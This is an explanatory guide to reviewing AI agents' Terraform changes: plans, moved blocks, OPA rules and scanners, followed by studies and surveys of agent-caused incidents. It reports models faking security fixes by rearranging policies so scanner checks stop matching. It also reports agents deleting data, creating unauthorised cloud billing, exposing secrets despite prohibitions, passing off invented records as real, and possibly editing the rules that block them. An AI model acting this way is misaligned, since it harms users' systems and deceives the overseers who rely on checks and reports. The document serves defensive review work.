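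The only way to be sure a backup works is to restore it. The team should load the newest backup into an empty database, never over the original, then compare the number of rows and start the application with it. Someone should record how long this takes, because the service would be down while a backup loads. The test should also assume that the original account or volume no longer exists. Such a test would have shown PocketOS in advance that its newest independent copy was months old.

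If an agent deletes something important, the first step is to stop it and withdraw its access. Abdelwahab observes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and can make the damage worse while trying to repair it. A person should then look for backups and undo options in the provider's console, and contact the provider's support staff before restoring anything over the damaged system. That person should not rely on the agent's assessment of whether recovery is possible, since Lemkin's data was restored by a rollback that the agent had ruled out.

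## Checking a proposed change before it is applied

A reviewer has more time to examine a proposed change than to approve a live command, which appears as one line of text and must be judged in a few seconds. Before the change is applied, the reviewer can read the edited lines, generate a plan, search it for destroyed resources and wider permissions, scan for passwords, test the plan against the team's rules, and then apply exactly the plan that passed. Each check misses some problems, and the others catch some of those.

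Suppose the checkout team asks an agent to give its Terraform resources clearer names. The agent edits a few files and opens a pull request.

### Reading the edited lines

One of the edits renames the entry for the production database:

```
- resource "aws_db_instance" "main" {
+ resource "aws_db_instance" "checkout" {
```

The agent has also updated every reference to the old name. The database's size, version and network settings are unchanged. Renaming a variable consistently in application code doesn't affect users, so a reviewer who mostly reads application code would probably approve this edit at once.

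Reading the changed lines is the best way to see whether the agent kept to its task, for example whether it edited files nobody had mentioned. But what Terraform will do also depends on the state file, which is normally not in the pull request.

### Running the plan

The plan for this edit ends with "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy".

Terraform identifies each resource by an address made up of its type and name, here `aws_db_instance.main`. HashiCorp explains that Terraform uses these addresses to match the old state to the new configuration. By default, it therefore treats a rename as a request to destroy the object at the old address and create another at the new one. The new database would be empty. HashiCorp's *Migrating Resources into a Module in Terraform* warns that moving a resource into a module (a reusable group of resources) has the same effect and can cause downtime or data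 loss.

The change can even leave the team with no database at all, which is worse than an empty one. Terraform may start creating the new database before it finishes deleting the old one, and AWS rejects a new database if its identifier is still in use. The creation can then fail while the deletion goes ahead.

Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting doesn't help here because it sits inside the renamed entry and now protects only the new address. AWS's deletion protection would still block the deletion if someone had turned it on.

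The fix is to add a "moved" block to the configuration. According to HashiCorp's *moved block reference*, it takes the old address and the new one:

```
moved {
  from = aws_db_instance.main
  to   = aws_db_instance.checkout
}
```

According to HashiCorp's *Refactor modules*, before Terraform plans the resource at the new address, it checks the state for an existing resource at the old one. If it finds one, it updates the address and leaves the real database alone. The plan now shows "0 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy", with a note that the resource has moved.

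A reviewer should read the full Terraform plan, not only its totals. A single deletion is easy to overlook among forty additions, and the totals don't show whether it removes an unused firewall rule or the customer records. The full plan lists every resource that Terraform would destroy. If Terraform has to replace a resource, the plan also marks the property that forces the replacement.

Plans have gaps too. Some values, such as an address that AWS assigns, don't exist until the apply step. AWS may also reject a request that looked fine in the plan, for instance because the account has reached a limit, and the apply then stops partway through. And a plan is only as accurate as the state file it is based on, as the first plan at DataTalks.Club showed.

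### Looking for wider permissions and public access

A change that destroys nothing can still give outsiders access. The reviewer should check the plan for an asterisk in an access policy, which often means "any action" or "any resource", and for the address range 0.0.0.0/0, which means the whole internet. The reviewer should also question any storage that becomes public and any new permissions for the agent's own role.

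The plan shows the text of each policy, but a role's actual access may depend on several policies, some outside the Terraform files. Cloud providers offer simulators that check whether a given role could perform a given action.

Many teams also run a scanner such as Checkov or Trivy, which compares Terraform files with a list of known weaknesses. These tools are fast and consistent, but a clean result is weak evidence of security if an agent wrote the change to get that result. In *TerraProbe*, Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026) asked three older models to fix one Checkov finding in each of a set of Terraform files. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite removed the finding in 83.3% of 96 repairs. The researchers could compare the plans from before and after 14 of its repairs to real-world files, and they judged that 10 had left the weakness in place. Across the three models, the share of these false fixes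 ranged from 57.1% to 71.4%.

In nine of the false fixes, the model had rearranged an access policy so that the check no longer matched it, but the policy still covered every resource. A reviewer who compared the permissions before and after would have seen that nothing had improved. The paper also reports that only 10.4% of Gemini's repaired files passed all of Checkov's rules, but the model had been told in the prompt to leave unrelated problems alone, which makes the figure less alarming.

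### Scanning for secrets

The reviewer, or preferably a program, should also search the edited files for passwords and keys. *GENSIAC* (Li, Grella and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example, an entry that creates a database user with the password "1234". Searching the printed plan instead would miss a password marked as sensitive, because Terraform hides it there.

Scanners that look for patterns miss passwords like tulip-4471 and also raise false alarms. *GENSIAC* describes a scanner that can mistake a string of zeros for 0.0.0.0, the address that opens a service to everyone. People learn to ignore a scanner that often raises false alarms.

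The scan should run on the developer's laptop before each commit, because a password in a pull request has already reached the shared repository.

### Policy as code

People forget to check things, especially in the tenth pull request of the day. Policy as code means rules that a program checks automatically before a change. A widely used program for this is Open Policy Agent (OPA), whose rules are in a language called Rego. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes how it works: another program supplies structured data, and OPA returns a decision. Terraform can export a plan as structured data, so a short rule is enough to catch the rename:

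```
package terraform

stores_data := {"aws_db_instance", "aws_s3_bucket"}

deny contains message if {
    some resource in input.resource_changes
    resource.type in stores_data
    "delete" in resource.change.actions
    message := sprintf("%s would be destroyed", [resource.address])
}
```

The second statement lists the types of resource that hold data, here databases and storage buckets. The rule checks every change in the plan and produces an error message for any that would delete a resource of these types. For the rename without the moved block, the message is "aws_db_instance.main would be destroyed", and the pipeline stops. With the block, the plan contains no deletion and passes. The rule also applies to replacements, because Terraform records a replacement as a deletion and a creation.

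A rule like this has to read the plan. A scanner that reads only the Terraform files sees a perfectly ordinary database called "checkout".

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) points out that such rules suit structural questions, such as whether a change opens a service to the public or exceeds a maximum set of permissions. They are much less useful for deciding whether a deletion is safe because other backups exist. *Agentic process evidence* notes that OPA also cannot compare a change with a requirement written in ordinary prose. If a user asks for "a test database" and the agent builds it in production, the plan may not break any rules.

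The rules can be wrong too. The rule above ignores DynamoDB tables, which also hold data, because they are not on its list. *RegoMender* (2026), a system that repairs faulty rules, uses corrections collected from 2,847 GitHub repositories that maintain Rego policies. For *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025), Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues had to correct 117 of the 458 OPA rules in a set of Terraform tests because the rules contained errors or were too strict. A team should therefore test a new rule on one plan it should block and one it should allow.

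### Applying the plan that passed

This work is wasted if the pipeline computes a new plan and applies that one instead. The pipeline should save the plan to a file and apply the same file after approval.

If someone has changed the state through Terraform since a plan was saved, Terraform rejects the plan as out of date. It won't necessarily detect a change that a colleague made directly in the AWS console, so a plan that has waited over a weekend is worth generating again. *AuthorityLens* (2026) lists saving a plan and applying a saved plan as separate tasks for an agent. A team can also separate them by giving the agent a role that can produce plans and reserving permission to apply them for the pipeline.

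### A study of 349,156 infrastructure pull requests

The best evidence on how often agents' changes need these checks in real projects comes from a study Barrak and colleagues published in October 2026. They collected pull requests from public GitHub repositories between January 2025 and May 2026 and sorted 349,156 of them by who had done the work.

Many agents aren't openly identified, so the researchers looked for traces of them. They classed a pull request as the work of a *disclosed agent* if an agent's account had opened it or its description carried an agent's signature. If a developer's account had opened it but at least one commit bore a trace such as "Generated with Claude Code", they attributed it to a *silent agent*. They separated out automation bots, which mostly update software versions and don't use a language model. They counted everything else as human, including any pull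 requests by agents that left no trace, so the agent figures are minimums.

Silent agents account for nearly all the recent growth in agent pull requests. Disclosed agents' monthly pull requests stayed between about 700 and 1,300 from June 2025 onwards. Silent agents overtook them in November 2025, and their monthly count kept growing. In May 2026, agents opened 8,057 pull requests, about 23% of that month's total.

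| Who did the work | Pull requests | Median lines changed | Merged | Difference from humans in the same repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 199,343 | 71 | 78.9% | |
| Silent agent | 27,842 | 302 | 87.4% | 4.0 points lower |
| Disclosed agent | 10,779 | 247 | 76.3% | 10.4 points lower |
| Automation bot | 111,192 | 26 | 51.8% | 29.9 points lower |

Agents' changes are about four times as long as people's, which makes them harder to read closely. Both typically contain the same number of commits, so each of an agent's commits is larger.

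Overall, projects merged a larger share of pull requests from silent agents than from people, but within any one repository they tended to merge a smaller share. The overall rate is higher because developers use silent agents mostly in repositories with high merge rates, so the comparison within repositories is fairer. Those repositories merged 86.2% of human pull requests, compared with 75.6% elsewhere.

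Projects merged 86.6% of pull requests in which a developer had pushed Copilot's commits, compared with 70.3% of those that Copilot opened itself. Developers may discard the agent's worst attempts before submitting, or maintainers may be stricter with work submitted under an agent's name. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

Differences in the kind of work don't explain the gap either. Disclosed agents create new infrastructure more often than people do (34.0% of pull requests against 21.4%) and extend existing infrastructure less often. After the researchers adjusted for this, the gap within repositories was still 8.4 points in the smaller sample they used. They also read 60 refused agent pull requests from the categories where agents did worst. Only four closures were explicitly about an agent having done the work. Some of the other pull requests had gone stale or been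 replaced by newer ones.

### Which changes carry the most risk

Barrak and colleagues used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to label 231,151 pull requests based on their edited lines. The labels recorded what each change did, whether it widened anyone's permissions, and whether it might destroy a resource that stores data. The table shows the labels for agents' changes.

| Type of change | Widened permissions | Might destroy stored data (tentative) |
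|---|---|---|
| Extending existing infrastructure | 24.1% | 5.6% |
| Creating new infrastructure | 10.5% | 2.5% |
| Modifying settings | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Migrating to another platform or tool | 12.3% | 25.3% |
| Removing resources | 1.7% | 27.9% |
| Restructuring the files | 2.0% | 15.2% |

An agent that adds a service to an existing system often has to grant that service access, so many of the widened permissions in the first row are probably legitimate. But nearly one extension in four widens access, so a reviewer should check the permissions in every one.

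The right-hand column is much less certain. The researchers tested the model's labels against their own on 240 pull requests, but only three of those were destructive, too few to show how reliable that label is. They also treat the categories for migrations, removals and restructuring as tentative. The restructuring figure is still interesting because restructuring is meant to leave the running system unchanged. Some of that 15.2% may be renames without a moved block, though the researchers didn't count those separately.

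None of this shows that agents are more dangerous than people. Silent agents widened permissions in an estimated 14.2% of their pull requests, compared with 9.8% for humans, but the researchers don't regard the difference as established. Agents scored lower than humans on the tentative measure of destruction.

### Equal rates of wasteful configuration

In the study, agents introduced six types of "sustainability smells" at almost the same rate as people (10.4% and 10.3%). These are configurations that may waste money or energy, such as oversized servers, logs that nobody deletes, and several servers with no automatic scaling.

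Barrak and colleagues paired each agent pull request with a human one from the same repository, opened at most 90 days apart. In 2,645 pairs, both pull requests changed AWS resources in Terraform. A program checked the configuration before and after each change and counted the new flaws. The odds of introducing at least one were 1.02 times as high for agents as for humans, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.25. That makes a large difference unlikely, at least for the six flaws the program checked for. Unlabelled agent work in the human group could be hiding part of a real difference.

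How often pull requests introduced flaws depended far more on the type of task than on whether an agent or a human wrote them. About 39% of agents' pull requests that created new infrastructure introduced a flaw, compared with about 40% of humans'. For changes to existing settings, both rates were under 3%.

The result is not direct evidence about leaks or outages. None of the six flaws is an exposed password, an open port, an excessive permission or a deleted database, and the researchers didn't follow the changes after the merge to check whether anything broke. An agent could, for example, do as well as people on server sizes and still delete more databases.

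One of the six does have an indirect connection. About 73% of the flaws that agents introduced were configurations that did not keep their state file in shared storage, as happened at DataTalks.Club. An automatic check for shared storage in each repository would catch most of the flaws in the study, whoever wrote the change.

### Merges without a second reader

These checks help only when people use them. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, studied merged pull requests from June and July 2025 in two large collections. They focused on those that changed application code and infrastructure together, about 4.5% of the agents' total. Depending on the collection, 43.1% to 56.2% of these were merged without outside review, in a median of under 31 minutes. When someone did review the change, merging typically took 16 to 50 hours.

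In the collection that covered both humans and agents, reviewers looked at about 73% of such changes by humans and 36.2% of those by agents. Agents' changes were also less likely than humans' to be reviewed when the contributor had no write access to the repository, which suggests that trusted developers merging their own agents' work explains only part of the gap.

The researchers' definition of infrastructure includes the pipeline that tests the code. If an agent edits both the pipeline and the code in one pull request, the altered pipeline tests the altered code, so a mistake in the tests can hide a mistake in the program. Similarly, in the rename example, an agent that can edit the policy rules can also remove the one that blocks its change. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend access controls on particular files. Changes to the pipeline and the rules should need approval from a named person,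 or both should be kept in a repository that the agent can't change.

These figures are more than a year old, and agents and working habits have changed since. One of the two collections is also missing 94.5% of Claude Code's pull requests because GitHub did not supply their file lists. And the person who merged a change may have read it without recording a review. But half an hour leaves little time for all the checks above, and surveys suggest that some teams would apply generated code without reviewing it.

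### Invented resources and arguments

Models don't reliably write correct Terraform, so reviewers need to check generated code carefully. The first test is `terraform validate`, which checks that the code follows Terraform's rules and uses only resource types and arguments that exist. Unlike `terraform plan`, it doesn't compare the code with the live system.

Early results were poor. Nekrasov and colleagues gave GPT-4o 458 Terraform tasks and counted 774 errors in the output. In 326 of them, the model used an argument that the resource doesn't accept, and in 44 it used a resource type that doesn't exist. The researchers searched the change history of Terraform's AWS plug-in and found that most of these names had never been valid in any version, so the model had made them up rather than used outdated ones.

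Newer models do better. In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) checked the code generated for 186 tasks by running validation, then a plan, then an OPA rule that tested whether the result matched the request. GPT-5.4 passed all three checks on its first attempt in 62.4% of tasks. Of the remaining tasks, 28 failed at validation, 14 at the plan and 28 at the OPA rule.

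A single attempt is a harder test than everyday use, in which an agent can read documentation and correct its errors. When Jouini let the older GPT-4o look things up, its pass rate rose from 41.4% to 70.4%. The rate reached 84.4% when the model could also see the error messages and retry up to three times. Invented arguments caused only 2 of its 29 remaining failures. They caused 27 of 69 for the small model Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, because the error message shows that an argument is wrong but doesn't give the right one.

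After the retries, GPT-4o still broke the OPA rule in 14 tasks. Three of these failures came from faults in the benchmark's rules and queries. In the other 11, the code passed once the model could read the rule. Many of those rules required a particular label, such as "example", that the request did not mention. A team that writes policies for its infrastructure should therefore show them to the agent as well as enforce them.

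### Valid code that is not secure

Code can pass Terraform's validation and plan steps and still leave a storage bucket unencrypted. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, measured this in May 2026 with 17 AWS tasks. They ran each model 510 times with different prompts, some of which listed the exact settings that security scanners check. The paper calls its Anthropic model Claude Opus 4, but the address it used was for Opus 4.5.

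| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid code | 80.4% | 85.3% | 78.6% |
| Valid code that also produced a plan | 88.5% | 73.1% | 75.6% |
| Valid code that passed Trivy, with detailed security instructions | 92.5% | 16.4% | 79.2% |
| Valid code that passed Checkov, with the same instructions | 23.1% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

Of the three models, GPT-5.4 wrote valid code most often and secure code least often. When the prompt didn't mention security, none of the models' files passed Checkov in the main comparison, and only 11 passed Trivy.

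The two scanners measure different things, which explains most of the gap between the last two rows. The researchers counted a file as failing Trivy only if it had a problem of medium severity or worse, but as failing Checkov if it broke any rule. The rules that the models broke most often require notifications when files change and a second copy of the data in another region. Many teams reasonably do without either. Checkov's 23.1% pass rate therefore doesn't mean that the other files were dangerous, and a team that uses Checkov should first decide which rules it cares about.

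Most of the failed plans were also less serious than they sound. In 346 of 413 cases across all seven models tested, the code needed a value, such as a name, that nobody had supplied and that a developer would type in.

Vargas and colleagues had no human code for comparison. Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, ran three scanners on 634 templates written by people and 1,196 files generated by twelve model configurations, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. For files of similar size, the scanners reported about 3.5 times as many findings per resource in the generated code as in the human code, and the rate for every configuration was between 3.21 and 3.87 times the human rate.

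Two features of the test probably inflate that number. Of the 100 prompts, 52 asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open login port, and a model that obeys such a prompt is doing what the user wanted. Without those prompts, every configuration still did 2.4 to 4.2 times worse than the human templates, depending on the configuration and on how one classifies the prompts. The human templates also came from just three public repositories of production-style and reference code, which may be more polished than the average company's files.

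This result is compatible with the near-equal rates in the pull request study, because the two studies measured different flaws at different stages. Shaw scanned raw output from a single prompt. By the time an agent's work reaches a pull request, the agent has usually seen the project's existing files, and a developer may have corrected the result.

Shaw's most useful finding for a reviewer is that the gap between models and people was widest in files with a single resource, at 4.9 times the human rate, and shrank to a statistically insignificant 1.4 times in files with twenty or more. Small changes therefore need careful review, but reviewers tend to study the big ones and approve five-line changes with little scrutiny.

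## How often failures occur, according to surveys

Barrak and colleagues did not follow agents' pull requests after the merge, so their study does not measure how often such changes break a live system. In several surveys, people responsible for such systems have answered a version of that question.

The highest figure comes from Spacelift's *2026 Infrastructure Automation Report* (2026), in which 93% of organisations had experienced at least one infrastructure incident caused by AI. In Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), 59% had experienced or suspected an AI-related incident. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that publishes security research, released two surveys within a week of each other in April 2026. In *Autonomous but Not Controlled*, 65% of respondents reported an incident involving AI agents, compared with 47% in *More Than Half of Organizations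 Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*. Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026) reports that Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research and consulting firm, found that agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of organisations.

| Survey | Sponsor's business | Respondents | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacelift, published June 2026 | Software for managing infrastructure as code | 406 IT decision-makers and platform leaders in North America, at organisations with at least 250 employees | An infrastructure incident caused by AI | 93% |
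| Teleport, December 2025 | Access control for infrastructure | 205 infrastructure security leaders, by telephone, at organisations with at least 500 employees | An AI-related incident, confirmed (35%) or suspected (24%) | 59% |
| CSA for Zenity, September and November 2025 | Security for AI agents | 445 IT and security professionals, online | A security incident involving an AI agent in the past year | 47% |
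| CSA for Token Security, January 2026 | Security for AI agents | 418 IT and security professionals, online | A security incident involving an AI agent or autonomous workflow in the past year | 65% |
| EMA for Cequence Security, published August 2026 | Security for applications and AI agents | 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents | An agent acting outside its intended scope or authorised access, including near misses | 65% |

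### What counted as an incident

Spacelift's 93% appears to cover much more than organisations where an agent damaged a live system. Alongside that figure, the company lists security misconfigurations that reach production, compliance violations, infrastructure drift and incidents caused by agents. Drift means the real infrastructure no longer matches the files that describe it, which may do no harm.

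Teleport's definition of "AI in infrastructure" is also broad. It includes chat tools for operations staff, compliance automation and software that detects incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*. A respondent could therefore report an AI-related incident without having any agents that make changes.

The two CSA surveys are harder to reconcile, because both asked similar people about the past year. With samples of this size, each figure has a margin of error of about five points, so chance doesn't explain an 18-point gap. The January survey came two to four months later, when more companies were using agents, but the two one-year periods mostly overlap. The wording probably mattered more. According to Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026), its survey also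 counted incidents involving an "autonomous workflow", a term that could cover a lot of ordinary automation. Each sponsor also helped write its own questionnaire.

EMA's 65% matches one of the CSA figures by coincidence. According to TechInformed, it combines the 29% of respondents who reported a measurable impact on their organisation with the 36% who reported a near miss that someone or something caught before it did material harm. In the CSA survey for Token Security, everyone who reported an incident also reported some material impact, so EMA's 29% is the closest comparison.

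A survey covering a shorter period can still produce a high figure. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey by Undo, which makes debugging tools. In July and August 2026, Undo asked 300 engineering leaders at large US and UK companies about the previous six months, and 81% reported a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools. These companies build complex, mission-critical software. The question covered application code, so an ordinary bug in a generated function would count.

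### Percentages of different groups

CSA reports that 61% of respondents had data exposed. It would be easy to read this as 61% of everyone in the survey, but CSA's press release also states that no respondent reported zero material business impact. If all 418 people had answered that question, the third who had no incident would have had no impact to report. The 61% must therefore be a share of the 65% who had an incident:

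0.65 × 0.61 = 0.3965

That is about 40% of all respondents, or 166 people. As a share of all respondents, operational disruption falls from 43% to 28%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* also lists unintended actions in business processes at 41%, which becomes 27%.

IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* makes the opposite mistake. It applies EMA's 29% only to the companies whose agents had overstepped, which would mean that 19% of the whole sample had measurable harm. But the 29% and the 36% with near misses add up to the 65% whose agents had overstepped, so both must be shares of the whole sample.

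In the survey for Zenity, 53% of respondents said that agents had exceeded their intended permissions, and 8% said that agents never do. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, concluded from this that scope violations are "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". His figure counts everyone who didn't answer "never", including people who may not have known.

### Misread prompts, exposed secrets and unapproved changes

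None of these surveys gives separate figures for misread instructions, credentials in plain text and unapproved changes to infrastructure. The closest is a survey by 1Password, which sells tools for managing passwords and other credentials. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports answers collected between May 26 and June 3, 2026, from 1,000 employees of US firms with at least 250 staff. Half were developers or engineers, and half worked in IT or security.

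*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes another survey, of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Three in four had encountered at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year. Zorz gives approximate figures for three kinds of these.

| Failure | Nearest result | Why it is not the same thing |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | 28% of developers who use agents had seen inaccurate outputs (1Password) | An output can be wrong even when the agent understood the request |
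| Plain text exposure | 28% of respondents said their company had had credentials exposed, leaked or improperly shared (1Password) | The question covered every key or account that a program uses, with or without an agent |
| Plain text exposure | 26% of respondents store secrets in plain text in a remote code repository (1Password) | These are people's own habits |
| Unapproved action | About 25% had an agent start an action nobody had approved (Zorz) | The action could be in any system, such as email |
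| Unapproved action | 41% said agents had accessed unapproved data (1Password) | Reading data is not changing infrastructure |

The figure for unapproved actions in Zorz's article is the most useful of these because respondents were describing something an agent did. The surveys contain almost no evidence about misread instructions, which is not surprising because a security manager who hears that a database has disappeared rarely sees the prompt that led to it. Controlled tests, such as those by Ji and colleagues, are better evidence for this type of failure.

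In 1Password's survey, 47% of developers also agreed that an agent of theirs had taken an unintended action after following instructions in untrusted content, such as a web page or an email. Atwell treats this as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. The statement also covers an agent that followed a colleague's old note in a document, so the 47% may include accidents as well as attacks.

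Teleport asked about two of the three failures, but only as risks, not how often they had happened. Asked for the main risks of AI in infrastructure, 59% of respondents chose configurations that are "confidently wrong" and 54% chose leaked secrets. In the same survey, 43% said that AI changes their infrastructure at least monthly without human oversight. Those changes aren't necessarily unapproved, since a company may have decided to allow them.

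In the 1Password survey, more companies had suffered disruptions or delays from credential problems, such as an expired or revoked key (38%), than had leaked a credential (28%). One network administrator described a major outage after an agent used an expired credential that nobody was tracking. A team that switches to short-lived credentials therefore has to automate their renewal.

### Where the 4.5-fold figure comes from

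Teleport's best-known result is that 76% of organisations with "over-privileged" AI had or suspected at least one incident, compared with 17% of those that followed least privilege. Teleport's press release describes this ratio as 4.5 times "more security incidents". That is wrong even if the survey's figures are accurate, because the percentages don't measure how many incidents each organisation had.

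The survey asked how the access given to AI systems compared with what a person doing the same task would get. Seventy percent of respondents said the AI had more. If those respondents make up the over-privileged group, the overall rate should be:

0.70 × 76% + 0.30 × 17% = 58.3%

This is close enough to the reported 59% to suggest that Teleport did divide the sample this way. The least-privilege group would then contain about 61 organisations, of which about ten had an incident. The ratio is imprecise because the group is so small, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 8. Even the low end is a large difference, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

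The 76% must also include suspected incidents. It amounts to 53% of the whole sample, and only 35% of the sample had confirmed one.

The labels are a bigger problem, because a program can have more access than a person would get without having more than its task needs. A program that watches a thousand servers, for example, has to be able to read from all of them. Companies also often give their staff far too much access, so giving a program the same access as a person does not amount to least privilege.

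Teleport claims on its website that least privilege "decreases incident rates by 4.5x". A single survey can't establish causation, and at least three other explanations are possible. A company that uses AI in more places will probably grant it more access and have more opportunities for something to go wrong. A company that has had an incident may investigate, discover how much access its AI had and report that in the survey, while a company without one may never have checked. And respondents who suspect an incident without proof may do so because they know the access is too broad.

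Teleport also found that organisations confident in their AI deployment had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the rest. This difference doesn't establish that confidence causes incidents, and Teleport leaves the cause open. It attributes the high rate in financial services (84%) to those companies being further along in adopting AI. The same explanation could account for much of the gap between the two access groups, but the report doesn't apply it there.

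Narrower access surely prevents some incidents, as the Kiro case suggests, but the survey isn't enough to measure how many. To measure that, researchers would need to compare incidents per change in the same companies before and after they narrowed their agents' access or, better, randomly choose some teams to narrow it first.

### From organisations to individual changes

If a company's agents make *n* changes in a year and each change independently has probability *p* of causing an incident, the chance of at least one incident that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, that chance is about 10% for a company that makes 100 changes and about 63% for one that makes 1,000.

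The same formula shows how little Spacelift's 93% reveals about the reliability of any single change:

| AI-assisted changes per organisation | Failure rate that would give 93% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 38 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 377 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 3,800 |

These rates are not estimates, because companies differ in size and mistakes tend to cluster. But the survey results are consistent with both a tool that fails once in 38 changes, which is unfit for production, and one that fails once in 3,800, which may be more reliable than the staff.

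Comparisons over time have the same weakness. If each change became half as likely to cause an incident but companies had agents make twice as many changes, the share of companies with at least one incident would stay at about 93%, and a survey next year could show no improvement.

The surveys also don't show how many incidents the same companies would have had without AI. Red Hat (2025) surveyed 600 IT professionals about the security of cloud-based software in general, and 97% had experienced at least one issue. As AI writes more of the configuration, it will be involved in more of these issues, even if it makes no more mistakes than people do.

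### How much respondents know

Few companies count both the changes and the failures, as they would need to do to calculate a failure rate per change. Only 15% of Spacelift's respondents track the volume of AI-generated infrastructure code passing through their pipelines, and only 20% track the error rate of AI-generated changes (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI infrastructure incidents hit 93%, Spacelift warns*). Most of the respondents behind the 93% figure were therefore relying on memory or on what colleagues had told them.

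Poor records can hide incidents as well as inflate their number. In EMA's survey, 46% of respondents could not easily produce a complete record of what a particular agent had done in the previous 30 days. Pogorelec (2026) reports a similar finding from Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor, in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions*. Just over a third of EMA's respondents knew of no agent acting out of scope, but some of them may have had no way to find out. Seven organisations said they usually first learned of such behaviour from a customer or another outsider.

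Every sponsor here recommends the kind of control it sells, and a vendor of agent security benefits from a survey showing that agents are unsafe. This doesn't mean that anyone falsified answers, and CSA's own analysts interpreted the data in both of its surveys. But a sponsor can raise a headline figure without dishonesty by counting near misses or suspicions, or by listing so many kinds of incident that almost every respondent recognises one.

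Spacelift's recommendations also go further than the data. It advises companies to copy its "Pioneers", the 19% of respondents with the most mature policies and automation. Only 7% of the sample had no AI-caused incident. Even if all of them were Pioneers, that leaves 12 of the 19 percentage points, so at least 63% of Pioneers had an incident. Their incidents may have been fewer or milder, but the 93% figure doesn't measure number or severity.

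Respondents are more believable about their own practices. They know whether their company has a policy or reviews generated code, and admitting that it doesn't makes them look bad. A third of Spacelift's respondents would apply AI-generated Terraform code directly to production without review, and another 43% would give it only minimal review. These answers describe what respondents are willing to do, and actual practice may be stricter, particularly where a pipeline enforces a check. Still, they are consistent with Soualhi and Suleiman's finding that many agent pull requests were merged without outside review.

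According to Spacelift's website, 78% of organisations use AI to generate infrastructure code "without review". Lagonsin gives the same 78% as generating it without *thorough* review, a much weaker admission that many careful teams might make.

The surveys are most persuasive where the same people's answers conflict. In EMA's sample, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave new agents just the access their task required. At least 61% were therefore confident about a limit that their own company did not set for new agents.

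## How often failures occur, according to incident records and tests

Survey respondents report what they remember going wrong across a whole company. Public incident records describe single events, usually with a date and a product name. Neither source shows how many chances an agent had to fail, but researchers who run a controlled test know that number.

### From 7,246 records to 188 cases

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), written for the data security company Cyera, draws on 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. The reports came from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's trackers, AI safety research, the security press and online threads about production failures.

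The researchers used a series of prompts to have Claude Opus 4.7 clean the data, pick out cases in which an organisation's own AI system had done damage, and group them. They then reviewed and adjusted the results by hand and ended up with 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of those, an autonomous system had directly harmed an organisation without any outside attacker.

More than 95% of the records therefore dropped out. A count of raw database entries would include many like the OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), which is about a product launch. The OECD's monitor picked it up because the model can hack well-protected systems.

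Halamish and Tokarev don't report how often the human reviewers overruled the model, so it is hard to judge how many cases the process wrongly kept or discarded.

| Category | Cases | An example from the article |
|---|---|---|
| Poor access control, bypassed safeguards and extra privileges | 59 | Claude Code created a Google Cloud project and billing setup that the user had not authorised |
| Exposed data and secrets | 22 | Claude Code showed secret keys in the terminal despite explicit prohibitions |
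| Damage: deletion and destroyed code | 65 | Claude Code, left alone for about 40 minutes, deleted large parts of a Windows drive |
| Damage: disrupted services or vehicles | 30 | Robotaxis froze and stranded their passengers |
| Damage: silent errors in data or code | 23 | Agents passed off invented records as real |
| Damage: financial loss | 19 | A coding agent stuck in a retry loop spent $4,200 in three hours |

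The four kinds of damage add up to 137, as the article states, but all six rows add up to 218, not 188. The article doesn't explain the difference. Some cases may belong to two categories, or the table may include some of the 344 cases that fell outside the 188. The article also gives 22 exposure cases in one place and apparently 18 in another, but neither figure brings the total to 188. Deletions are the largest group, but they outnumber access control cases by only six, so correcting for the 30 surplus entries could reverse the order.

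Many of the cases have nothing to do with infrastructure. Besides the robotaxis, they include a trading agent that lost 62% of its capital in 17 days. They also include Claude Code moving about 1,446 units of a dollar-linked cryptocurrency between a user's accounts when it should only have closed one position. One of the exposure cases is a publicly accessible database that held 3.7 million customer records from a Sears chatbot. A person may simply have set up the database incorrectly.

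Halamish and Tokarev sorted the cases by their effects, so misread instructions don't have a category. If an agent deleted the wrong database because of a vague request, the case would count as a deletion.

### What the records can show

A collection like this is good evidence that certain failures happen outside the laboratory, to many users and with several different products. Halamish and Tokarev found that coding agents working without a confirmation step caused most of the deletions. A team can use that finding to decide which actions to restrict, even without knowing how common the deletions are.

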